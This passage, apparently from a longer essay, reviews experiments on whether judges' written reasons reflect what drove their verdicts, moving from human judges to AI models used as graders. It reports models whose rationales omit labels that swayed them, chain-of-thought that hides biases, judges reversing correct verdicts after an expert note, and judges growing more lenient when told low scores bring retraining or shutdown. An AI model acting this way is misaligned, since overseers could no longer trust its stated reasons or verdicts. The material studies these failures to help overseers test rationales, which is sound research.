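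Put formally, each judge i has two possible votes, Yᵢ(1) on the first version and Yᵢ(2) on the second, where 1 means upholding a conviction and 0 means overturning it. Nobody ever sees both votes from the same judge. But the share of the first group that upholds the conviction, minus the share of the second group that does, estimates the average of

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(2)

over all the judges. That average measures how much the changed fact matters to them as a group.

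### The two generals

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment of this kind with 32 US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes for an appeal, adapted from a real one, before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had commanded the army of a country next to Bosnia. During the Bosnian war he oversaw supplies of ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group that he knew was killing civilians, and a trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed on one point of law. The prosecution argued that knowingly giving substantial help was enough for guilt. The defense argued that the help also had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and both sides agreed that his was not.

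Each judge read about one of two generals. The Serbian general had mocked the tribunal and told it that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The Croatian general had expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. A court may consider remorse in sentencing, but remorse after a war has no bearing on whether a man committed a crime during it.

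Each judge also received one of two earlier rulings by the same appeals court. One favored the prosecution by rejecting the "specific direction" requirement, and the other favored the defense by including the requirement in a passing definition. Both were weak precedents, because a judge could reasonably find that neither settled the general's case. The two generals and two rulings made four versions of the appeal, so the experimenters could measure the effects of the defendant and the ruling separately. Law professors surveyed about the experiment predicted that the ruling would matter more than the defendant.

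The study's *Online Appendix* reproduces every judge's vote and reasons, which give these counts:

| General | Earlier ruling favored | Judges | Upheld the conviction | Mentioned the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | Prosecution | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Serbian | Defense | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Croatian | Prosecution | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Croatian | Defense | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Thirteen of 15 judges (87%) upheld the Serbian general's conviction and 7 of 17 (41%) upheld the Croatian general's, a gap of 45 points. Spamann and Klöhn calculate that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred such experiments. The earlier ruling made no detectable difference. When it favored the prosecution, 61% of judges upheld the conviction, and when it favored the defense, 64% did.

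Anyone who read only the judges' reasons would have guessed the opposite. Twenty of the 32 judges discussed the earlier ruling. Ten followed it, and ten explained why they did not have to. A court opinion can respectably reject or adopt a dictum, which is a remark that an earlier court did not need to decide its case and that therefore does not bind later judges. Several judges who convicted despite a ruling in the general's favor wrote that its definition was a dictum. A judge who had the other ruling conceded that it was a dictum too, but wrote that "this dicta should be transformed into decisional law."

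No judge gave the general's character as a reason. The judge who came closest upheld the Croatian general's conviction and mentioned his remorse only to dismiss it, faulting him for not condemning the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over."

The experiment is small, and a standard approximation puts the true gap between about 16 and 75 points. Three judges also seem to have pressed the wrong button, since they gave reasons for the opposite of the vote they entered. Correcting those votes narrows the gap to 40 points. The two generals differed in several ways at once, including nationality, later career, remorse and the towns their allies attacked, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that reuses the data, reports that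 81% of the US judges recognized names or places in the case. Some may have treated the general in the Serbian version more harshly because they remembered the siege of Sarajevo, which appears only in that version. Their reasons would still omit this influence, but it is different from disliking an unrepentant defendant.

The judges wrote their reasons at the end, so writing them probably had little effect on the votes, although a judge may have silently worked out the same argument beforehand. The experiment therefore tests whether the written reasons reveal what swayed the judges, not whether the reasons affected the votes. The order may also affect the bias, since *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that judges who had to write reasons before deciding were less affected by negative feelings toward a defendant.

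### More judges and a smaller effect

Spamann and colleagues extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The gap between the two generals shrank to 9 points, which could more easily be chance (p = 0.06). The 299 include nearly all the original US judges and 47 Chinese judges, most or all of whom Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) had already studied in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*. The gap among those 47 was 23 points. The US judges are about a tenth of the sample and the Chinese judges about a sixth, so together they account for roughly seven or eight of the 9 points, which leaves very little for the other five countries. Judges in some of those countries had little room to differ, because nearly everyone upheld the conviction whichever general's case they had, including 94% of judges in Argentina.

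Outside the United States, the experimenters added a third, much stronger precedent for the defense. Judges given this precedent still upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges given one that favored the prosecution, a difference that might be due to chance. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points. Mentioning the precedent may therefore be a weak sign that it had some influence, but the evidence is inconclusive (p = 0.14).

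After submitting their reasons, the judges set a prison sentence. To prevent typing errors, the instructions included an example of how to enter a number of years, and the experimenters randomly set that number to 10, 25 or 40. Judges who saw a higher number tended to set longer sentences, by about a year and a half for each additional 15 years in the example, according to one of the paper's regressions. So a legally irrelevant detail can affect a judge, but because the judges had already given their reasons, we don't know whether they would have mentioned the example.

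In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary case, a lawsuit over a car accident, and varied the law and how sympathetic the parties were. They registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The different result may be because a war criminal who jokes about his victims is much easier to dislike than a party to a car accident. But the 45-point effect is probably also an overestimate, as effects often are in small experiments with striking results. If sympathy had no effect in the accident case, reasons that left it out were accurate in that respect.

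The kind of person deciding also matters. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools on the same type of 2 by 2 case. Sympathy had a detectable effect only on the judges' decisions, and the law only on the students'. The two groups also wrote different reasons. The students may have treated the case as an exam, where following the precedent is the expected answer. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Holste and Spamann conclude that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, are likely to tell us how courts decide. Extending results from human judges to AI judges calls for the same caution, and researchers have since tested language models directly on the war-crimes appeal.

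### Judges who may not cite precedent

Judges have an obvious reason to leave improper influences out of their opinions. The Chinese experiment instead concerns the influence of earlier rulings, which lawyers in many countries would gladly cite. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier rulings as the basis for a decision, except for a small number of "Guiding Cases" that it selects and edits. Liu and colleagues attribute the ban partly to a fear that case law would make judges too independent of the Communist Party. In a 2004 survey they cite, 62% of 130 judges in Guangdong Province said earlier cases had little or no influence on their decisions. But in interviews with Western scholars, Chinese judges described using earlier cases for guidance.

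Liu and colleagues gave 48 judges from Zhejiang Province the war-crimes appeal in Chinese. Each judge received either one of the two weak precedents from the US experiment or the stronger one. The stronger precedent was the tribunal's real ruling in the case that the experimenters had adapted for the appeal, with the names changed, so all its relevant facts matched the general's. The court had acquitted the defendant because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. A judge who followed that ruling would have to overturn the general's conviction.

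Six of the ten judges (60%) given the strong precedent overturned the conviction, compared with 3 of 21 (14%) and 3 of 17 (18%) given the weak precedents. The judges spent an average of 2.9 minutes on the earlier ruling and only 0.8 minutes on the tribunal's statute. Yet only 14 of the 48 (29%) mentioned the ruling in their reasons, and six of those did so to reject it.

Of the six judges who overturned the conviction after receiving the strong precedent, five did not mention it. One of them wrote that supplying weapons to another country is a normal government decision, so no individual should answer for it. Another reasoned that an officer who disobeys a military order may face the death penalty. Those arguments might have persuaded them without any precedent, but judges given a weak precedent could have made the same arguments and rarely voted to overturn. Among the 34 judges who never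 mentioned a precedent, five of the eight with the strong one overturned the conviction, compared with three of the 26 with a weak one. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because the precedent judges received may also have affected whether they mentioned it.

The result depends heavily on the votes of ten people. Seven of the 48 judges gave reasons that didn't fit the law or the facts. Without them, the share of judges who overturned the conviction under the strong precedent falls to 50%, compared with 11% and 20% under the weak ones, and the differences among the three groups are no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Four other judges withdrew their data after learning what the study was about. The judges may also have thought that an international court expected them to follow precedent, although more of them would then probably have cited it.

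The US and Chinese judges differed more clearly in what they wrote than in how precedent affected their votes. About 63% of the US judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their votes, while 71% of the Chinese judges did not mention one, even though the strong precedent apparently changed several votes. We can't conclude from the votes that only the Chinese judges follow precedent, because the Americans never saw the strong precedent and the two weak ones made little difference in either country.

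The US judges left out the general's character and the Chinese judges left out a relevant ruling. A simpler explanation than embarrassment about bias, which could explain only the first omission, is that judges write the kinds of reasons their legal system accepts, regardless of which factors influenced their votes. The Chinese judges were anonymous and risked nothing by citing the precedent, so they may have left it out more from professional habit than to conceal it. One Chinese judge departed from this habit by listing, among the reasons for upholding the Serbian general's conviction, that he had "spoken arrogantly."

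If AI judges write in a similar way, a judge told to assess accuracy and clarity will write about those, whatever influenced its verdict. An overseer could then be wrong to assume that a factor in the rationale mattered, or that a missing factor was left out because it was harmless or shameful.

### How to argue for a biased result

A judge swayed by an irrelevant fact still has to justify the decision in writing. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges do this. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, they first confirmed that legally irrelevant facts could shift decisions, then examined the judges' arguments. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the result and disputed whether a law applied. They also inferred or denied that an act had caused a harm or that someone could have foreseen the harm, and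 drew different conclusions from the same facts. These are all ordinary parts of legal work, so finding one in an opinion gives a reader no reason to be suspicious.

Two judges in Spamann and Klöhn's US experiment illustrate the technique of disputing causation. Both had received the ruling that rejected the "specific direction" requirement, and both accepted that substantial help was enough for guilt. The judge assigned the Croatian general's case overturned the conviction on the ground that he had not contributed substantially to the crimes. This judge wrote that the general had not commanded the unit or been at the scene, and had only provided general support to an army also fighting a legitimate war. The judge assigned the Serbian general's case upheld the conviction, finding strong evidence that his aid had a substantial effect on the armed group's ability to commit the crimes.

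The two generals had provided the same kinds of aid. The defense had told the court that the appeal concerned only the "specific direction" requirement, so the first judge acquitted the general on a ground the defense had not raised. Each set of reasons, read alone, looks like a careful application of the rule, but they contradict each other on whether the same help was substantial, so at least one of them is unsound. This does not prove that either judge was biased, because two judges can disagree in good faith about what counts as substantial. But a judge who wanted, perhaps without realizing it, to acquit a remorseful man could have done so by finding that the help was not substantial.

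AI judges' criteria are at least as flexible as those of human judges. An AI judge can describe an extra paragraph as thorough in one answer and as padding in another, and either description may be fair. To check whether a label caused the difference, an overseer has to compare what the judge writes about the same paragraph with and without the label.

### Finding the judges who were swayed

In these experiments the judges worked alone and anonymously on a foreign tribunal's case, and their decisions sent no one to prison. The US judges' reasons averaged 94 words, much shorter than a published opinion. Colleagues and law clerks may also challenge an opinion's reasoning before publication, which could expose a weak argument or help polish it. Spamann and colleagues reply that judges working alone also decide many real cases in about an hour, on a limited record and without a hearing.

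Researchers can sometimes experiment on real opinions instead. *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022) used Wikipedia articles that law students had written about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and affected the wording of their opinions. A judge who found a case this way would presumably cite the case but not Wikipedia, so here too the opinion would omit part of what influenced it. But experimenters can't randomly make real defendants more or less likable, so the evidence on sympathy still comes from invented cases.

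Studying more judges would make the estimates more precise, but would not show which individuals were swayed. Suppose the US percentages are exactly right for federal judges in general, so that 87% would uphold the Serbian general's conviction and 41% the Croatian general's. Then at least 45% of judges would uphold the Serbian general's conviction but not the Croatian general's. If some other judges leaned the opposite way, the figure could be as high as 59%, the share who would acquit the Croatian general.

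None of the 13 judges who upheld the Serbian general's conviction wrote anything about his character. If no judge leaned the opposite way, about six of them would have upheld either general's conviction, and the other seven or so voted as they did because of who the defendant was. Leaving character out of the reasons was accurate for the six, but for the seven it omitted what had decided the vote. Neither the experiment nor the written reasons can show which judges belong to which group.

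With an AI judge, an experimenter can observe both votes and compare the two rationales. But many models generate text partly at random, so the verdict may change between two runs of the same version. The experimenter has to run each version several times before attributing a change in verdict to the general.

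## Do the factors an AI judge cites match the factors that move it?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges, again varying the defendant and the precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant was did not. This matched the results for law students rather than those for federal judges. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge, but failed.

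An opinion that discussed the precedent and left out the general's character would therefore have described GPT-4o's decisions fairly well. Posner reported a similar pattern in an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. AI models and human judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner called the AI a formalist, meaning it followed the rules and disregarded sympathy. But he said it was unclear whether the reasons an AI gives are what motivate its decisions.

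His caution is justified, because a model unaffected by one irrelevant fact may still be affected by others. The general's remorse did not affect GPT-4o's verdicts, but in another experiment a false date label on an answer did, and its rationales never mentioned the date.

### Two tests of a rationale

A rationale can omit a factor that affected the verdict, or cite one that didn't. An overseer can look for omissions by changing something the rationale doesn't mention and seeing whether the verdict changes. They can check a stated reason by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether the verdict stays the same.

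In the example about why the sky is blue, the judge preferred answer B, which carried a physics teacher's label, "because it also explains red sunsets". Moving the label to A tests whether it influenced the verdict without being mentioned. Deleting the sentence about sunsets from B tests whether the stated reason mattered. If the judge switches to A when the label moves but still prefers B without the sunset sentence, the rationale probably named the wrong factor.

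The deletion test is harder to interpret. B might have had two merits that were each enough to win, so it still wins after one is deleted. To check for this, the overseer can delete every merit the rationale cites, or run the judge many times to see whether B wins less often. If the verdict does change, the cause is still unclear, because deleting a sentence makes the answer shorter as well as less informative.

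The test for omissions comes from research on models that answer questions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step reasoning could justify an answer caused by a bias in the prompt without mentioning the bias. In 2025 Chen and colleagues showed that models also followed hints without acknowledging them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behavior without planting a hint. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, in one case comparing the hemispheres. It also incorrectly answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 runs, in one case arguing that "south of" means little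 for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model was much less accurate on one version and the errors fit its general lean toward yes or no on questions of that kind. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking trace. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which would produce contradictory answers without any rationalization. But they found signs of the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

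### From raw verdicts to two rates

Researchers who test AI judges usually report two rates. The verdict shift rate is how often verdicts change when a cue changes and all else stays fixed. The acknowledgement rate is how often rationales mention that cue.

An overseer suspects that a judge favors answers by teachers. The overseer collects 200 pairs of answers to school science questions and labels one answer in each pair as a teacher's and the other as a student's. The judge compares every pair three times: once with the teacher label on A, once more with exactly the same prompt, and once with the labels swapped. These are the first five pairs:

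| Pair | Teacher label on A | Same prompt again | Teacher label on B | Does a rationale mention a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | No |
| 2 | B | B | B | No |
| 3 | A | B | B | No |
| 4 | A | A | A | Yes |
| 5 | A | A | B | Yes |

In pair 1, the label seems to have determined the verdict, but the judge didn't mention it in either rationale. In pair 3, the verdict also changed with the label's position and the judge again didn't mention the label, but the verdict changed even when the overseer changed nothing, so the label may not have been the cause. In pair 4, the judge mentioned the label in a rationale, although it made no difference to the verdict.

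Over all 200 pairs, 60 verdicts changed when the labels swapped, and 16 changed when the prompt stayed the same. Subtracting the second number from the first gives

(60 − 16) / 200 = 22%

The raw shift rate is 30%, so more than a quarter of it is probably random variation.

The direction of the changes provides a check. Suppose that 52 of the 60 went to the answer that had gained the teacher label, and 8 went to the answer that had lost it. Random changes should go both ways about equally often and cancel out, so the net shift toward the label is

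(52 − 8) / 200 = 22%

The two calculations agree because I chose the numbers to fit a judge that only ever favors teachers. If it favored teachers on some questions and students on others, the net shift would be smaller than the corrected flip rate. With 200 pairs, the true net shift could plausibly be between about 15% and 29%.

To measure the acknowledgement rate, the overseer reads the 400 rationales from the two label positions and finds that 20 of them, or 5%, mention a label. The overseer also needs to know which pairs those 20 come from. Suppose only six come from the 60 pairs whose verdicts changed. The label caused about 44 of those changes, so at least 38 happened without either rationale mentioning it. The overseer should also read what the 20 rationales say about the label, because a judge that writes "I am setting aside the fact that A is by a teacher" mentions the label but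 denies its influence.

Repeating the prompt measures only random variation. A judge that always gives the same output for the same prompt might still change its verdict after any small edit. The overseer can measure this sensitivity by swapping labels that should not affect the verdict, such as "received on Monday" and "received on Tuesday". Tapwal and colleagues include a similar placebo among their label changes.

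### Labels that move verdicts

Marioriyad and colleagues ran the test for omissions on six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added a made-up sentence about each text, for instance that one was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the two sentences. These labels gave the text's source or date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

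The table gives the results for three kinds of label on the stories. A positive shift means the judge favored the story labeled "new", "human" or "educated". Mentions are the percentage of rationales that referred to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentions | Human or AI: shift | Human or AI: mentions | Education: shift | Education: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
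| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The clearest case is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Swapping the dates moved its choices by 71 points, and none of its rationales mentioned the date. A person reading them would have no reason to suspect that the judge preferred new stories.

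On the factual explanations, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%. These mentions would have warned a reader about the bias, but the dates still shifted Gemma's verdicts by 37 points and Qwen's by 32. The other four judges, including GPT-4o, never mentioned the date on these questions, though it shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points.

But a mention did not reliably indicate influence either. On the same explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen in 46%, although their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points respectively. The acknowledgement rate also includes rationales for verdicts that the label did not change. This does not affect a rate of zero, but Qwen's 57% could include many comparisons in which the date did not matter.

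The paper defines its shift measure in two ways. The text describes the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, which is the raw 30% in the teacher example. The table captions describe the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two label orders, which is the net 22%. The published figures must be net differences, because some are negative and a share can't be. Claude 3 Haiku therefore changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories.

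A net difference close to zero can result from opposing preferences that cancel out. Gender labels produced shifts between −6 and +4, which rules out a strong general preference for men or women, but the judges could still favor men on some questions and women on others. Random changes also tend to cancel out, which helps here because Marioriyad and colleagues report no repeat runs. Random variation should be low anyway, because they set the models to choose the most probable token each time.

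Some of the labels may also have been relevant. A scientific explanation dated 1950 may be out of date, and a judge that cannot check every fact might reasonably take that into account. This defense is much weaker for short stories. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges are generally more susceptible when the task is creative, and the human-or-AI labels fit that pattern, with GPT-4o's shift rising from 6 points on explanations to 16 on stories. But the dates moved at least five of the six judges more on the explanations, perhaps partly because it is reasonable to trust old science less.

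The prompt asked for the choice before the explanation, so the experiment tests whether the judges' explanations reveal what drove their choices, not whether the explanations influenced those choices. The prompt also told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, which may help explain why they didn't mention other factors. Like the human judges, they may have given only the kinds of reasons their task called for.

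*The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same preferences for texts labelled new or expert, and again almost never mentioned the labels. The study adds results from a newer Gemini model, but it is not an independent replication because it used the same two datasets.

### Judges who hear about the consequences

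Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, kept the responses the same and varied what they told the judges about the consequences of the scores. Three judges marked 1,520 responses, ranging from harmless through subtly harmful to plainly dangerous, as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. The other three conditions each added a notice: models with consistently low scores would be retrained, models with consistently low scores would be permanently shut down, or models with high scores would be released to millions of users. Each judge marked every response in all four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

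The judges tended to become more lenient when a notice described the consequences of their scores. In the most extreme case, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without a notice and 23.3% with a notice that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. The paper's abstract links this drop to retraining and shutdown, but the results table lists it under the notice about wider release.

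The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and notice, but averaging their detailed results for the same two sets of prompts gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Unsafe verdicts became less common in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, notice, dataset and type of response, became more common in 16, and were unchanged in 10.

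The 72 combinations are not independent tests, because the researchers compared all three notices with the same baseline run. If a judge happened to be strict in that run, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient. Lax and Rader's objection about votes in the same Supreme Court case applies here too.

The conditions also differ in more than the consequences, because each notice adds a paragraph marked as important context, which the baseline lacks. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, but it did not, so perhaps any official-sounding paragraph would have had the same effect. A notice of the same length about something harmless would have helped to separate the effect of the consequences from that of the added paragraph.

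The paper's most striking result comes from a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's thinking traces. Unlike the explanations in the label experiment, these traces came before the verdict and could have affected it. The search found no reference to retraining, shutdown or release in any of the 4,560 traces that the paper counts, though its full results for this judge cover only 3,460 judgments. This is suspicious because the search terms included "consequence", "permanently" and "production", and at least a few traces about dangerous requests would probably contain such words by chance. The search may have missed them. Someone would have to read a sample of the traces to find out, and until then the label experiment is better evidence that judges leave out factors that affect their verdicts.

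### Changing the reason that a model cites

Lawyers cite precedents as grounds for their conclusions, so altering a precedent is an obvious way to test whether cited grounds affect a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) had seven open models decide legal questions, rather than grade answers, and name the legal authority behind each decision. In one task, CaseHOLD, a model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and picks the missing holding, the legal point that the cited case stands for, from five options. The researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", a stock name for anonymous parties, in the 24 of 30 excerpts where they found one. Depending on the model, this changed between 0% and 21.7% of the answers.

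The name of the case usually made no difference, but the legal rule it stands for may still have mattered. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the rest of the excerpt may contain enough to identify the holding. Lawyers often use a case name as shorthand for a rule, and someone who knows the rule can apply it without the name. To test whether the rule influenced the answer, an experimenter would have to change the rule.

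Their other tests change more than a name. They used the facts of real cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether a state had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life, and then whether it had violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. The verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases. They also reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning. This useful control changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so a raw count of changes can be misleading.

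It is hard to say how often the verdicts should have changed, since a state can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the correct answers differed. In a similar test on confidentiality agreements, models changed their answers in 50.0% to 66.7% of such cases, though there were only 12 per model. That is a poor result, but the test can't distinguish a model that disregards the clause it names from one that considers it carefully and misreads it, since neither would change its answer.

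In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their legal judgments correctly when a decisive fact changes. People with legal training edited one such fact in each of 500 Chinese criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, and decided in advance how the outcome should change. Kang and colleagues then counted how often a model changed its cited statute, charge or sentence in the direction the law required. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 43% of cases. A version trained on worked examples did so in 61%, and one with further training that rewarded accurate and coherent legal reasoning did so in 83%. When the worked examples came from a teacher model that explained backward from the known result, the final figure was only 60%.

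Kang and colleagues take the 83% as evidence that the written reasoning drives the decision. But the edits changed the facts of the case and left the model to write new reasoning. A model could respond directly to the quantity of drugs, write reasons to match, and still pass the test. The figures do show how far a reader can trust that a cited fact matters to the decision. If the untrained model writes that a sentence reflects the severity of the injury, a reader has reason to doubt it, because changing a decisive fact often failed to change that model's decision as the law required.

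*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasons for preferring one answer to another, which is closer to what an AI judge does. It studied scalar reward models, which give no reasons for their scores. A separate language model was given two answers, told which had scored higher, and asked to propose features that might explain the difference. If the proposed feature was concrete examples, the researchers had a model add one to the lower-scoring answer and remove one from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A proposed reason passed only if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it.

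Both edits are needed because a feature might raise a poor answer's score but be unnecessary to a good one, or removing it might lower the score only by damaging a well-written passage. Of the reasons GPT-4o proposed, only 35% to 38% passed both tests, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller explainers to produce the kinds of reasons that passed, and 38% to 48% of the reasons these explainers gave passed both tests. The edits could change more than the feature being tested, since adding an example usually adds length as well.

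These results concern an outsider's guesses, so they don't measure the accuracy of a judge's own rationales. But an overseer could compare the two by asking an AI judge for its reasons, asking another model to guess them from the same two answers and the verdict, and testing both sets with the same edits. If the judge's own reasons pass no more often than the guesses, its rationales reveal no more about its preferences than an outsider could work out.

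### Newer judges that can check the evidence

Most of the judges in the label experiments were models from 2024 and early 2025. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a software bug. Before deciding, they could check the agent's work by running code, querying databases and opening files.

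Each judge assessed the same work three times, and the experimenters took the majority verdict. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and ran the judge three more times. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Across all five datasets, it overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts. Using majorities reduces random variation but doesn't remove it, so a small part of these figures may be due to chance.

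Giving weight to an expert can be reasonable. Because the note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong, and Sonnet 4.6 switched to the right verdict in 30% of those cases. Sonnet followed the note more often when it was right than when it was wrong, perhaps because Sonnet compared the note with its own findings or because its wrong verdicts were on closer cases. When the experimenters told Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion, it abandoned only 5% of its correct verdicts after seeing the note, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones.

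Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each judge's work with and without the note and sort the harmful changes into three types. In 67% of Sonnet's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated much as it had without the note, stated the right conclusion, and then reversed its verdict to agree with the expert. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then failed the work anyway. In other cases the judges invented evidence or a new requirement, or stopped looking once they found something that fit the note. The open models made these other errors more often. Opus 4.7 was one of the three sorting models and also broke ties, so it was partly classifying its own mistakes.

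A careful reader can detect some of these failures without running an experiment. If a judge writes that all the rows moved correctly and then fails the work, its reasons contradict its verdict. A reader can also catch invented evidence by checking the database. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for stories labeled as new is harder to detect from its rationales, because a favorable comment on the newer story's plot can be reasonable.

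In runs with more steps, the note overturned more of the two Claude judges' correct verdicts but fewer of the open models'. The correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in size. The longer investigation may not have caused the Claude judges' errors, because difficult tasks may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording in a related task, in which Sonnet 4.6 had to say which kinds of error an agent had made. A note that asserted an error had far more effect than one that only asked the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. A bare label was often enough to sway the older judges. Newer models may be less susceptible to labels, but the tasks are too different to establish this. Sonnet was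 looking for errors in work it could inspect, while the older judges were choosing between stories, where there is often no fact that decides which is better.

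## Does writing the reasons first change the decision?

Many judges say that writing an opinion can change the result. A judge starts with one outcome in mind, finds that no respectable argument leads to it, and decides the other way. Judges say that such an outcome "won't write". Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1995 that it was not so unusual to change a rationale, or even a result, partway through for this reason. Richard Posner, another appeals judge, remarked that reasoning that seems sound in the head may look half-baked on paper. If they are right, drafting helps cause the decision in these cases, because the judge would have decided differently without it.

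The published opinion would still contain only the final argument, so a reader would never learn that the judge first tried to write the opposite. The claim also assumes that bad results are harder to defend than good ones, but the Chinese judges whose arguments Liu and Li examined found ordinary legal grounds for biased decisions. Judges' own accounts are unreliable here because they remember the drafts they had to abandon but can't notice a biased result that was easy to justify.

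### Reasons before or after the verdict

Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested whether writing reasons first changes the verdicts of serving Chinese judges. In one experiment, the judges considered a case in which a poor man, rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle, hit another man, who then needed 56 days of hospital treatment. The law required the driver to compensate the victim in full for lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges gave their verdict before writing their reasons, and others wrote their reasons first. Of the 44 judges who decided first, 14 (32%) voted for full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 (65%) who wrote first. All the judges wrote reasons, so the difference came from the order. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about three of every thousand such experiments.

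The second set of experiments, with 145 judges from Zhejiang Province, introduced an irrelevant reason to dislike the defendant. Robbers smashed the defendant's car windows, took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and hit them, killing one. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate or excessive self-defense, and set a sentence. About half of them also read that she was a government official, that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery. Liu randomly assigned the judges to decide at once, to write reasons first, or to wait at least a minute before deciding.

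| | Decided at once | Wrote reasons first | Waited a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence, no bribe | 0.74 years | 0.62 years | 0.65 years |
| Average sentence, bribe | 2.04 years | 0.96 years | 0.98 years |
| Convicted, no bribe | 55.6% | 60.0% | 47.6% |
| Convicted, bribe | 70.8% | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Average confidence in the decision | 71.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% |

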